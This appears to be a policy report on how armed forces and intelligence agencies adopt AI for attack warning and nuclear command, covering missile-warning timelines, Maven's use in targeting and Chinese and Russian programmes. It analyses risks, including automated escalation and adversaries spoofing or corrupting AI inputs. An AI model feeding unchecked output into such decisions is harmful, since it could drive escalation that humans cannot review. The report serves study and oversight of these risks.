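# How fast militaries and intelligence services adopt AI for warning, and why

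## What is intelligence warning, and where can AI enter it?

Intelligence warning, which practitioners call indications and warning, is the work of detecting signs of a coming attack or crisis and conveying them to someone who can act. An indication is a piece of evidence, such as field hospitals going up near a border, and the warning is the message analysts base on it. Cynthia Grabo, one of the first scholars of the subject, treated it as an axiom that a warning does not exist until a policymaker has received it and knows they have. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, quotes her and draws two more conditions from the literature, that the message must arrive while there is still time to act and that it must persuade the recipient. Warning too early is also a fault, because leaders stop listening if they keep hearing of attacks that never come.

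Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. Software that learns from data could now do more of it, including some parts that people have so far reserved for themselves.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is a judgement, made days to months ahead, that an adversary is preparing or deciding to attack. American and British intelligence services warned their governments about three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). Germany and France did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious, and the invasion surprised them.

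Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun or is about to begin. The standard case is a missile launch. A satellite detects the heat of the rocket's exhaust, and within minutes a crew in a command centre has to report whether the missile threatens North America. The satellites, radars, computers and crews that do this make up an early-warning system.

Official usage is looser than these definitions. Proctor notes that during the Cold War, American intelligence agencies treated strategic warning as their own responsibility and left tactical warning to the fighting forces. Later writers have distinguished the two by time, by the scale of the threat, or by the rank of the person who receives the message. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, defines strategic warning as notice that may come from minutes to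 days or longer before hostilities. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, points out that this definition combines two different ideas. An official who promises AI for "strategic warning" may therefore mean processing radar returns or reading a foreign leader's intentions. In this report, missile detection counts as tactical warning, whatever the official label.

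### NC3, and two kinds of automation

Warning of a missile attack travels through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to receive nuclear warning, make decisions and send orders. The American system has an estimated 250 or so separate parts, from radars and satellites to airborne command posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must ensure that weapons always launch when the president orders it and never launch otherwise, two requirements that are in tension. Other nuclear states have built quite different systems, and much less about them is public, so most of what follows describes American practice.

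*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces automation in this field to SAGE, a 1950s air-defence system that used one of the first computer networks to link early warning of Soviet bombers with the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Radars able to detect ballistic missiles followed in 1961, and infrared satellites in the 1970s. The software behind such systems follows fixed rules that programmers write in advance. For example, it raises an alert if a heat signature exceeds a set level or a track fits a ballistic path.

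A machine-learning system instead gets its rules from examples. Its builders show it many of them, such as recorded heat signatures labeled "missile" or "not a missile", and during this training the software adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers fit. It then applies those numbers to new data. A language model is a system of this type whose examples are text. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explains that an engineer can, at least in principle, trace how conventional software got from input to output, but nobody can do this with an advanced learning system, because its "rules" are a mass of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Such a system may pick up patterns that no programmer thought to write down, but its errors cannot be traced to a faulty line of code.

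Whether nuclear warning "already uses AI" depends on which of these the speaker means. Much of nuclear warning has run on fixed rules for sixty years.

### From sensor to order

Copple borrows a four-step chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. Intelligence services detect an enemy's action or miss it, analysts interpret it correctly or incorrectly, leaders decide whether to act, and their action helps or does harm. This report divides the chain into six steps because machines do very different amounts of the work at each.

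**Collection** is almost entirely automatic for missile warning. Infrared satellites detect a launch within about a minute, and ground radars pick up the missile later, in mid-flight. Warning of an adversary's intentions draws on satellite images, intercepted messages, agents' reports and newspapers, and people decide most of what to look for. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* proposed that learning systems should redirect sensors as events change, and that sensors should filter their own data before sending it. Software could also monitor the sensors for odd readings that point to a fault.

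**Processing.** At this stage, computers pick the event out from the background. The STRATCOM instruction lists the aurora and solar glare among the things that can look like a launch. According to the instruction, operators can balance the rate of mistaken reports against the system's ability to do its job, but they can never bring the chance of one to zero, a limit that software cannot remove. Commanders facing short-range missiles in a regional war accept more false alarms in exchange for speed, while the instruction requires near-perfect reports for warning of an attack on the United States. Fixed-rule software then calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time to impact. Learning systems could improve the sorting. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing one for the US Space Force that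 uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In strategic warning, the equivalent task is reading, and a language model can translate, sort and summarise far more text than any team of analysts.

In the interpretation stage, somebody has to work out what a detected event means. The main safeguard in missile warning is to compare two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared and radar, so that a single natural quirk or equipment fault does not cause errors in both. Even a confirmed launch may be a test, or a missile aimed at someone else, and Agahi doubts that software has the political and military context to tell. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, the radar on Oahu worked and its operators reported a large group of aircraft about an hour beforehand, but the duty officer took them for American bombers.

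Strategic warning is mostly interpretation. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that people still did most of this work, with AI tools in a few specialised uses. It described AI as promising for tracking the indicators of conflict across more data than analysts can handle, and for laying out possible outcomes straight after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect.

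**The decision to warn.** An early-warning system automatically raises its first alert when the data cross a preset threshold, and people quickly take over. Under the 2011 instruction, crews who warn regional commands must take two separate actions before a missile report goes out in peacetime, and they confirm the report by voice on a conference line. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce the two actions to one. Strategic warning has no preset threshold. Analysts and their managers argue over whether to issue a warning, how to word it, and whether to give it high, moderate or low confidence. A language model could draft the text, attach a probability, or flag when the evidence passes a threshold the analysts agreed on beforehand.

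Machines contribute to the leader's decision through decision-support systems, which are software that sorts, interprets or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. American command centres already have versions that follow fixed rules and show leaders who are short of time their response options and the consequences of each. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI versions to also recommend courses of action within moments by drawing on all the incoming data at once.

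**The response.** After a president chooses a response, pre-programmed software helps compose an authenticated launch order, and crews verify it before they fire. Saltini and her colleagues think AI could be used for adaptive targeting, which means continuously re-ranking targets as new intelligence comes in. The response to a strategic warning is usually slower and less mechanical. A government may reinforce a border, call its allies or publish what it knows.

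### How long a leader has

A missile fired from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to reach the continental United States. Much of that time is spent detecting the missile, checking the detection, and getting an order to the American missile silos before the warheads hit them. The president is usually estimated to have less than ten minutes left to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces gives this figure.

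Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, reconstructs the decision minute by minute. Warning crews must state their confidence in the threat four minutes after launch. The head of STRATCOM briefs the president at about minute nine, and the president has seven minutes to deliberate, from minute ten to minute seventeen. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows more time to establish that the attack is real, which leaves the president two or three minutes at best.

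In Blair's timeline, ground radars, the second kind of sensor, detect the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen. Saltini and her colleagues describe the American system as one that triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems agree. If Blair is right, that can be true of the confirmed alert but not of the first call to the president, who would begin deliberating with only satellite data. Better software could help at this point, but trusting it would be risky.

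The deadline is partly a matter of choice, because it binds only a president who wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, stresses that no rule obliges a president to do so, and that the United States could absorb a strike and still retaliate with its surviving forces. Officials have long been uneasy about the hurry. A Carter administration critique, among the declassified papers that the National Security Archive (2019) published, accepted that a president could decide within minutes but objected to a policy that would require it.

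### Two routes to automated escalation

The standard safeguard against handing such decisions to machines is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve a given decision before it takes effect. Since 2022, American policy has required one for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to extend the requirement back into the warning process, but it is unclear how far. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain that runs from raw satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the president, with no people involved along the way. This would formally satisfy the rule because a person still makes the decision, but that person would have only the machine's information to go on.

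Automated escalation means that a conflict grows worse either because machines act on their own or because a person follows machine output that they would have rejected on reflection. The same article illustrates the first with an AI system that has authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If those satellites also served the other side's nuclear forces, its leaders might take the attack for the start of a nuclear war, even though no AI controlled nuclear weapons. The second is made more likely by a seven-minute deadline and by automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People can still reject a machine's warning, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false.

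A ban on machines launching weapons prevents the worst form of the first route but does little about deference, which can occur even without AI inside NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries most about systems adjacent to NC3, such as image-recognition software or a language model that helps to write an intelligence assessment. Their output can shape what a leader believes about a crisis days before any launch, and the leader may not know that a machine contributed. Strategic warning, which happens over a longer period and has few formal rules, is therefore as much a part of the problem as the missile radars.

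Two questions remain. The first is what determines how quickly armed forces and intelligence services adopt learning systems for these steps: the limits of the technology, the habits of the institutions or the orders of politicians. The second is whether slow adoption is safer, given that the people and fixed-rule machines now doing the work have also raised false alarms and missed real attacks.

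## How far has AI been adopted for warning?

Armed forces have adopted AI faster for some jobs than for others. By late 2026, American staffs were using it every day to pick bombing targets, while the crews who watch for missile launches still worked mostly with fixed-rule software, as far as outsiders can tell. Intelligence analysis is somewhere in between and is the hardest to place, because agencies announce far more than they document.

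### Targeting: Maven in the Iran war

The best-documented military AI is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the contractor Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, when a team of about 45 people tried to get software to spot possible terrorist targets in hours of drone video. The system now draws on more than 179 data feeds, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026). Image-recognition models mark objects in the pictures, and the system shows these objects alongside other intelligence. During the war with Iran, it helped staff identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By then it also contained language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

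The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. On 8 April the White House reported that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying the campaign had used Maven for strike missions "across the entire battle space". It also reported that activity on the classified version rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily use of the language models, counted in tokens (the word fragments they read and write), rose by 4,425 percent and at one point reached roughly 20 billion. Use kept growing after the opening campaign, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 personnel were using the platform by September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything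 app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, repeats an account from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the American government. The official said that operators used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, that image recognition raised this to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000 by streamlining the operators' work. Manson gives the 1,000 and 5,000 figures as what the system *could* process in a day. Both accounts seem to come from Manson's reporting, so they count as one source. Neither defines "process", which might mean that software has flagged an object or that a person has checked it and put it on a list.

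At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have processed 190,000 in 38 days, but the campaign bombed only 13,000, or about 340 a day. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly found that the campaign settled at between 300 and 500 a day. Something other than Maven's capacity must have limited the rate, presumably the supply of aircraft and munitions, or of worthwhile targets.

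American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. But the forces were working from a long-standing target list at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, according to CSIS's other assessment. Strikes on targets already listed are weak evidence of how fast software finds new ones, and Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first-day total was not necessarily due to AI.

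These numbers don't measure whether the targets were the right ones or whether the bombing worked. On the first day a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. If that is correct, processing the intelligence faster would not have caught the error. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Steckler judges that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran without bringing strategic success. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, similarly said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in the war.

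These gaps concern how well Maven works, but there is little doubt that the military has adopted it. No use of AI for warning has a comparable public record.

### Intelligence analysis

Much of what Maven does would be useful to a warning analyst. A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it can sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries of them, and some of its 100,000 users presumably work on warning. It is harder to find evidence that they use it to judge what an adversary is about to do. Official statements also often don't distinguish what an agency has announced, such as the "AI-first" force called for in the department's January 2026 strategy, from what it has tried out and what its staff use every day.

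NGA clearly uses some AI routinely. The agency runs its own offshoot of Maven, and its official describes image recognition as part of the daily production of targets. Steckler thinks such models detect predefined categories of military equipment reasonably well. Counting tanks or aircraft at a base is also one of the oldest ways to gather indications, so the same software could contribute to a warning even if nobody calls it a warning system.

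The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) have disclosed less. The CIA built a language-model tool called Osiris, which summarises unclassified and commercially available material. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the American agencies were using it routinely, but for help with reading. The DIA's best-known project, MARS, aims to replace an old database of foreign forces and facilities with one that software helps to keep current. A better record of where an army is normally based would help analysts notice when it moves. But analysts must also judge why it moved, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people were still doing most of that work in 2025.

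### The Northern Command experiments

US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), which defends the American homeland, did try to build AI directly for warning. It ran three Global Information Dominance Experiments between December 2020 and July 2021. According to NORTHCOM, the first was a digital table-top exercise to prototype AI alerts about the movements of a major power's forces, and STRATCOM was among the commands that took part. FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats* reports that the second introduced live tests of data sharing and that the third expanded both those tests and the early-warning systems. Eleven commands joined the third. The Watch (2021) reported that one stage of that experiment dealt with delivering rapid indications and warnings, and that in another, real forces responded to simulated threats.

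General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, explained the method to reporters using the example of a car park. Software counts the cars at a site of interest over time and detects changes in the number. Staff set the limits that trigger an alert, and can then point another sensor at the site to see what is happening. VanHerck said the result was "days of advanced warning" (Defense One, *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*, 2021).

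The experiment used only data that American satellites, radars and other sources were already collecting. VanHerck said that in the past an analyst might never have opened a particular satellite image, whereas software now examined it within minutes. The command therefore gained days by detecting changes sooner, which is different from foreseeing an attack days ahead. Defense One's account gives no rate of false alerts. Car parks fill up for many reasons, and an exercise with simulated threats cannot establish how often such software would raise false alarms in an ordinary year.

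In 2022 the department's leaders gave the series to its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and told it to rework the experiments around joint command and control, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) describes the thirteenth round, in April 2025, by which time the experiments ran about every 90 days. The main achievement was a network that passes data between front-line units and headquarters over poor connections, and officials left parts of it in the Pacific for real use. They also reported adding language-model tools for intelligence, logistics and directing fire. The results did not include early warning, which had been the whole subject of the first experiment.

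The department delivered a "minimum viable capability" for joint command and control in early 2024, according to Defense Daily's *DoD CDAO 'Expanding The Aperture' For AI Experimentation Campaign*, and MeriTalk reported a spin-off series for data integration problems. The department clearly kept experimenting and kept its data infrastructure. NORTHCOM's alerts may survive inside some larger platform, but the public accounts of the later rounds don't establish whether they do.

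### Nuclear early warning

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged in a June 2026 War on the Rocks article that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, which was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They thought some nuclear work was continuing, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

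Yuan (2026), writing on Chinese views of the subject, says that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into NC3. The two judgements are compatible, because software that detects intruders on an NC3 network counts as integration even if it never processes a missile report.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is the most detailed public survey. For the United States, it lists AI in maintenance and mission planning for the B-52 bomber, management of the warhead stockpile, and diagnostics for communications equipment, as well as a plan for up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories to use OpenAI's models, partly for work on nuclear security. Its summary of American uses does not include missile warning. Many of the entries are systems where AI "may have been" added, so the list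 is closer to an upper limit on adoption than to a record of confirmed uses. There is even less evidence on India, where Saalman found only a few academic papers on AI in missile defence.

American missile-warning organisations have so far described mostly possibilities and research. Space Systems Command, which acquires equipment for the US Space Force, has given two examples of possible tools: an application that would tell a warning crew instantly what type of missile they are tracking, and another that would analyse the indicators of a launch. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory is experimenting with machine learning to combine readings from different sensors, and names the infrared satellites and the newer low-orbit tracking satellites as the most likely places for AI. Northrop Grumman's false-track filter was also still in development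 when Agahi described it.

Integration is easier to see in the work done before a launch. Werner (2026), in *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'*, reports that American agencies and contractors are working on tools to disrupt missiles before they take off, a period the trade calls "left of launch". This requires them to detect launch preparations. In a passage reprinted by ISS Tracker, one speaker described the final period before a launch as a matter of indications and warnings, and said that separate programmes often fund the different kinds of analysis. An official of the Space Development Agency, which is building a new constellation of missile-tracking satellites, said there that "our job really starts at launch". Intelligence agencies handle the work before then, and they already use machine-learning systems on imagery. Searching thousands of satellite images for a mobile launcher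 that has left its shelter is very close to what NGA's models do for targeting.

Adoption therefore seems to be fast for warning tasks before a missile ignites and slow for those after, with the change coming at roughly the moment of ignition. Software that reports a launcher on the move is classed as imagery analysis, not nuclear AI. In a crisis, its output could still reach a president hours before the missile-warning crews had anything to report. Shanahan worries about this adjacent influence, which a count of the AI inside NC3 leaves out.

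AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear war. Conventional campaigns require them to find, hit and re-check thousands of moving targets, while nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners mostly chose long ago. This argument is persuasive about choosing targets, but it does not apply to warning, because mobile launchers and submarines move and their owners try to hide them.

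### China

The same commentary attributes to a study of China's military a finding that the study does not contain. It says that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once" in the study, which covered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), does not discuss nuclear decisions, and the commentator inferred the claim from that omission.

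The inference is weak because of how they built the collection. They gathered requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, aimed mainly at companies that had not worked with it before. The collection excludes classified requests, and they found none for major weapons systems. Many of the projects were small and had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests they were prototypes. For this first report, they also set aside most requests concerning satellites, where missile warning projects were most likely to appear. The PLA would be unlikely to advertise AI work for nuclear command to new companies, so we would expect the search to find nothing whether or not such work exists.

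The study is more informative about strategic warning. Several requests were for tools to forecast social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One was for software to tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain kinds of event and predict where they would lead. Another was for a language model to detect early signs of an epidemic. Probasco and colleagues stress that they cannot tell which requests produced a working system. Comparing the 9,000 requests with the 343 AI-related contracts that an earlier CSET study found among PLA records from 2020 would not measure growth, because the earlier study counted equipment contracts and the newer one counts requests for a much wider range of goods and services.

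On Chinese missile warning, Saalman writes in the summary that China has integrated AI for decision-making into radars and early-warning platforms, but the examples given show only research and perhaps some fielded radar software. A state aerospace company began work in 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. An air force academy reportedly worked on predicting the path of hypersonic gliders. The one contract for an "early warning platform" was for detecting cyber threats.

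China is building early-warning capabilities towards a launch-on-warning posture, meaning that it could fire its missiles after detecting an attack and before the warheads land. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues that this increases the incentive to process warning data with AI. Under launch on warning, China's leaders would have only minutes to decide, as an American president would. The foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* adds that the Chinese military's drive to react faster and merge data from many sensors weakens the safeguard of having two independent kinds of sensor agree.

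Chinese specialists disagree about whether this is wise. Saalman cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies wrote in April 2025 that AI in NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. This public disagreement suggests that Beijing had not settled the question, although scholars may not know what the armed forces have already installed.

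### Russia

There is very little public evidence on whether Russia has adopted AI for warning. Its most visible military AI is in the war in Ukraine, where Steckler reports that many drones on both sides now carry some AI but still depend on human pilots. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, but this was a statement of ambition.

Discussions of Russian nuclear automation usually cite Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Western writers call the Dead Hand. Its designers meant it to pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Because of that purpose, and because it dates from a time when such systems followed fixed rules, Perimeter doesn't show whether Russian crews now use learning systems to interpret radar or satellite data. It is unclear from public sources whether Russia is well behind the United States in this or somewhat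 ahead.

### How secrecy tilts the comparison

Secrecy hides some of these tasks more than others. Maven has a commercial supplier that profits from publicity and a department that wants to be seen using AI, and both release totals but decline to discuss results. That probably makes targeting look more successful than it has been. Missile warning has no comparable promoters, and its operators have good reason to conceal how the system works, because an enemy who knew what the software looked for could try to fool it. A learning system might already be sorting infrared data somewhere without any public trace, so adoption in this field may look slow partly because it is not announced.

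Announcements create the opposite bias, making adoption look more advanced than it is. Agencies often issue a press release when they start a pilot, but not when they quietly drop it. Someone who read only the 2021 coverage of the Northern Command experiments would have concluded that AI warning was about to enter service.

Comparisons between countries are especially unreliable. Saalman found that the United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second, so part of any apparent American lead reflects how much the country publishes. Even American documents can take years to become public. The STRATCOM instruction on missile warning that Hayes analysed in July 2026 dates from 2011 and became public through a freedom-of-information release. With a similar delay, the rules for a learning system installed in 2026 might not be public until about 2041.

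## Why is warning harder to automate than targeting?

A targeting officer needs to know whether an object is a tank, which somebody can check within hours, while a warning analyst needs to know whether the tank's presence means war is coming. Some of the caution about AI in warning has technical causes that would remain even if every officer and analyst were keen to adopt it. Attacks are so rare that developers have few examples to train models on and most alarms are false, and the attacker is usually trying to mislead whoever is watching.

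### Examples and feedback

Developers of image-recognition software for targeting have plenty of labelled pictures to train it on. Tanks of one model look much alike, and an analyst who spots a wrong label can correct it. A campaign like the one against Iran produces new examples every day. Even so, good datasets have to be built with care, according to *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the US Air Force combines intelligence to find and track targets. The study also advises analysts to learn the limits of a system's training data so they can anticipate its errors.

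Warning offers far less training data than targeting does. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that AI needs many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. Surprise attacks by one state on another are rarer still. There were probably fewer of them in the past century than the number of pictures a developer would want for training a system to recognise a single model of lorry. They also differ from one another. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and the Egyptian crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 have almost nothing in common that a sensor could pick up.

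Feedback on warnings is also ambiguous. If an agency warns of an attack and none comes, the warning may have been wrong, or the enemy may have called off the attack after seeing the defender mobilise. A developer who labels the case a "false alarm" might be training the software to ignore signs of a planned attack.

### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real. If p is the chance of an attack on that day before the alarm sounds, then:

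P(attack given alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

In a quiet period, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a million. Over a million such days, there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be right about 1% of the time. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, and an alarm from the same system would be right about 91% of the time.

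| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is right, with a false alarm 1 day in 10,000 | Alarm is right, with a false alarm 1 day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 91% | about 99% |

The right-hand column shows what better software could achieve. Even if engineers cut false alarms tenfold, which would be a major success, ten alarms out of eleven would still be false in quiet times. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference. The same detector would do very well in targeting. If one in every 100 objects it examined were a tank, about 99% of the objects it flagged would be tanks.

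For an alarm on a quiet day to be right even half the time, the system could give a false alarm only about once in 2,700 years. Nobody could confirm such a rate by watching the system run. Thirty years without a false alarm would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one every ten years. Developers can replay old sensor data and simulate new events, but a simulation includes only the glitches that someone thought to add.

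The same calculation shows why a false alarm is most convincing in a crisis. An alarm from this system multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900, whatever the odds were before. If sunlight glinting off a cloud triggers it in a calm week, the crew has good reason to doubt it, but if that happens while two nuclear powers are threatening each other, they have good reason to believe it. In this example, a crew that believed every alarm during the crisis would be right ten times out of eleven. The one false alarm in eleven is the dangerous case, because the forces are already on alert and the leaders already expect the worst.

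Even the 91% may be too high, because it is based on false alarms being no more common in a crisis. In a crisis, both sides may be moving forces, jamming signals and relaxing their own checks. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, an alarm would be right only about half the time. Leaders may also count political tension twice when they judge an alarm from a learning system. Such a system may draw on news and troop movements as well as sensor data, so its estimate may already include the tension that leads them to take the alarm more seriously. An infrared satellite measures only heat, so a leader can reasonably combine its alarm with what diplomats are reporting.

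### When is a warning worth giving?

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth passing on. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed warning, and assume that being right costs nothing. If the probability of attack is p, warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

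Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on the response as well as on the alarm's accuracy. If a missed warning is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. That might suit a decision to wake an official or point another satellite at the site, and the quiet-day alarm in the example would just about meet it. The threshold rises to 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. Someone might set it that high for launching nuclear weapons, since a mistaken launch would start the war everyone was trying to avoid. The crisis alarm, at 91%, would meet that threshold, but not if the crew had slightly underestimated how often the system is wrong.

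No model can set how much weight to give false alarms and missed attacks, because the weights depend on what a government values. Data can help with parts of the problem, such as estimating the cost of putting bombers on alert or the number that would survive an attack. But training examples don't show how many needless mobilisations are worth accepting to avoid one surprise attack, or how much the lives of people in the other country should count. A language model would give a number if asked, but the number would come from its training text and its developer's choices, neither of which is accountable to voters. The weights also vary between countries. A state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, loses less by waiting than one whose forces might not survive.

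Any alarm threshold implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack, even if the designers never considered it. Setting software to raise an alarm whenever it calculates a probability of attack above 50% weights the two errors equally. A programmer makes that judgment if no commander has chosen the threshold.

### The SCSP and Turing study

The most detailed public study of AI for strategic warning is by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who wrote it for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of literature, interviewed officials, academics and company staff in late 2024, and concluded that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical crises with high accuracy.

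Among the tools they found, those that forecast further ahead are less specific. Some score a country's risk of instability up to two years ahead, but policymakers learn nothing new from a rating that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, weeks or months ahead. The most specific predict where something will happen, but usually no more than a week in advance and only in places that already get close attention, such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

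They blamed two main problems, the first being a shortage of data. Weather forecasters can predict rare cyclones because a cyclone is an extreme version of an ordinary storm, and they have records of many storms. Wars are less regular, and the people who recorded them weren't doing it to train software. Most collections hold a few hundred samples at best, while the authors wanted tens of thousands of events, each with its background conditions, trigger and aftermath. Information about crises that didn't lead to war is especially scarce, and a model needs it to learn to distinguish them from crises that did.

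The other problem is that individuals are hard to predict. Leaders can be impulsive or opportunistic, and they may hide their intentions even from their own officials. Sometimes the person who matters is someone no agency would have thought to watch, like the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. The authors thought AI could show that a country was volatile but would struggle to identify when violence would break out.

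Their remedy was a programme in three phases. Governments would first collect and standardise the data. They would then run a set of specialised models side by side and let analysts compare the results. Last would come a single simulation of how conflicts start, with artificial data added to the historical record. For a rough idea of the cost, they borrowed the Congressional Budget Office's 2019 estimates for new military space organisations:

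| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 40–300 | under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| Set of specialised models | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| Single simulation | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

These are costs by analogy, mostly for staff and facilities. The authors warned that the computing for the last phase could cost billions more.

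The study's account of the current data is convincing, but its proposed remedy is less so. It argues that better data would overcome many of the technical obstacles, but no database contains a decision that a leader has not yet made. A dataset of tens of thousands of events would also have to include riots, coups and small civil wars, and it is unclear how much these would help a model predict a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The successes the study mentions are consistent with these doubts. Raven Sentry, an American system in Afghanistan, predicted Taliban attacks, which were frequent enough to learn from. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but that was one event, and one correct prediction is weak evidence without a count of the same system's false alarms.

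Some of the officials interviewed suggested testing whether a model would have predicted Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks from what analysts knew beforehand. This might work for a model trained only on data from before the attack in question. But an ordinary language model has been trained on thousands of accounts of both attacks, and instructing it to ignore them doesn't reliably remove what it has learned.

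### Deception and spoofing

Warning is hard to automate partly because attackers usually hide their plans. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2026), Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, argues that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprise. Brenner thinks the data needed to avoid surprise will often be missing, because some targets are hard to gather intelligence on and because law and classification keep the government from combining data it already holds. Adversaries can also corrupt data or use their own AI for spoofing, feeding a system false signals made to look real.

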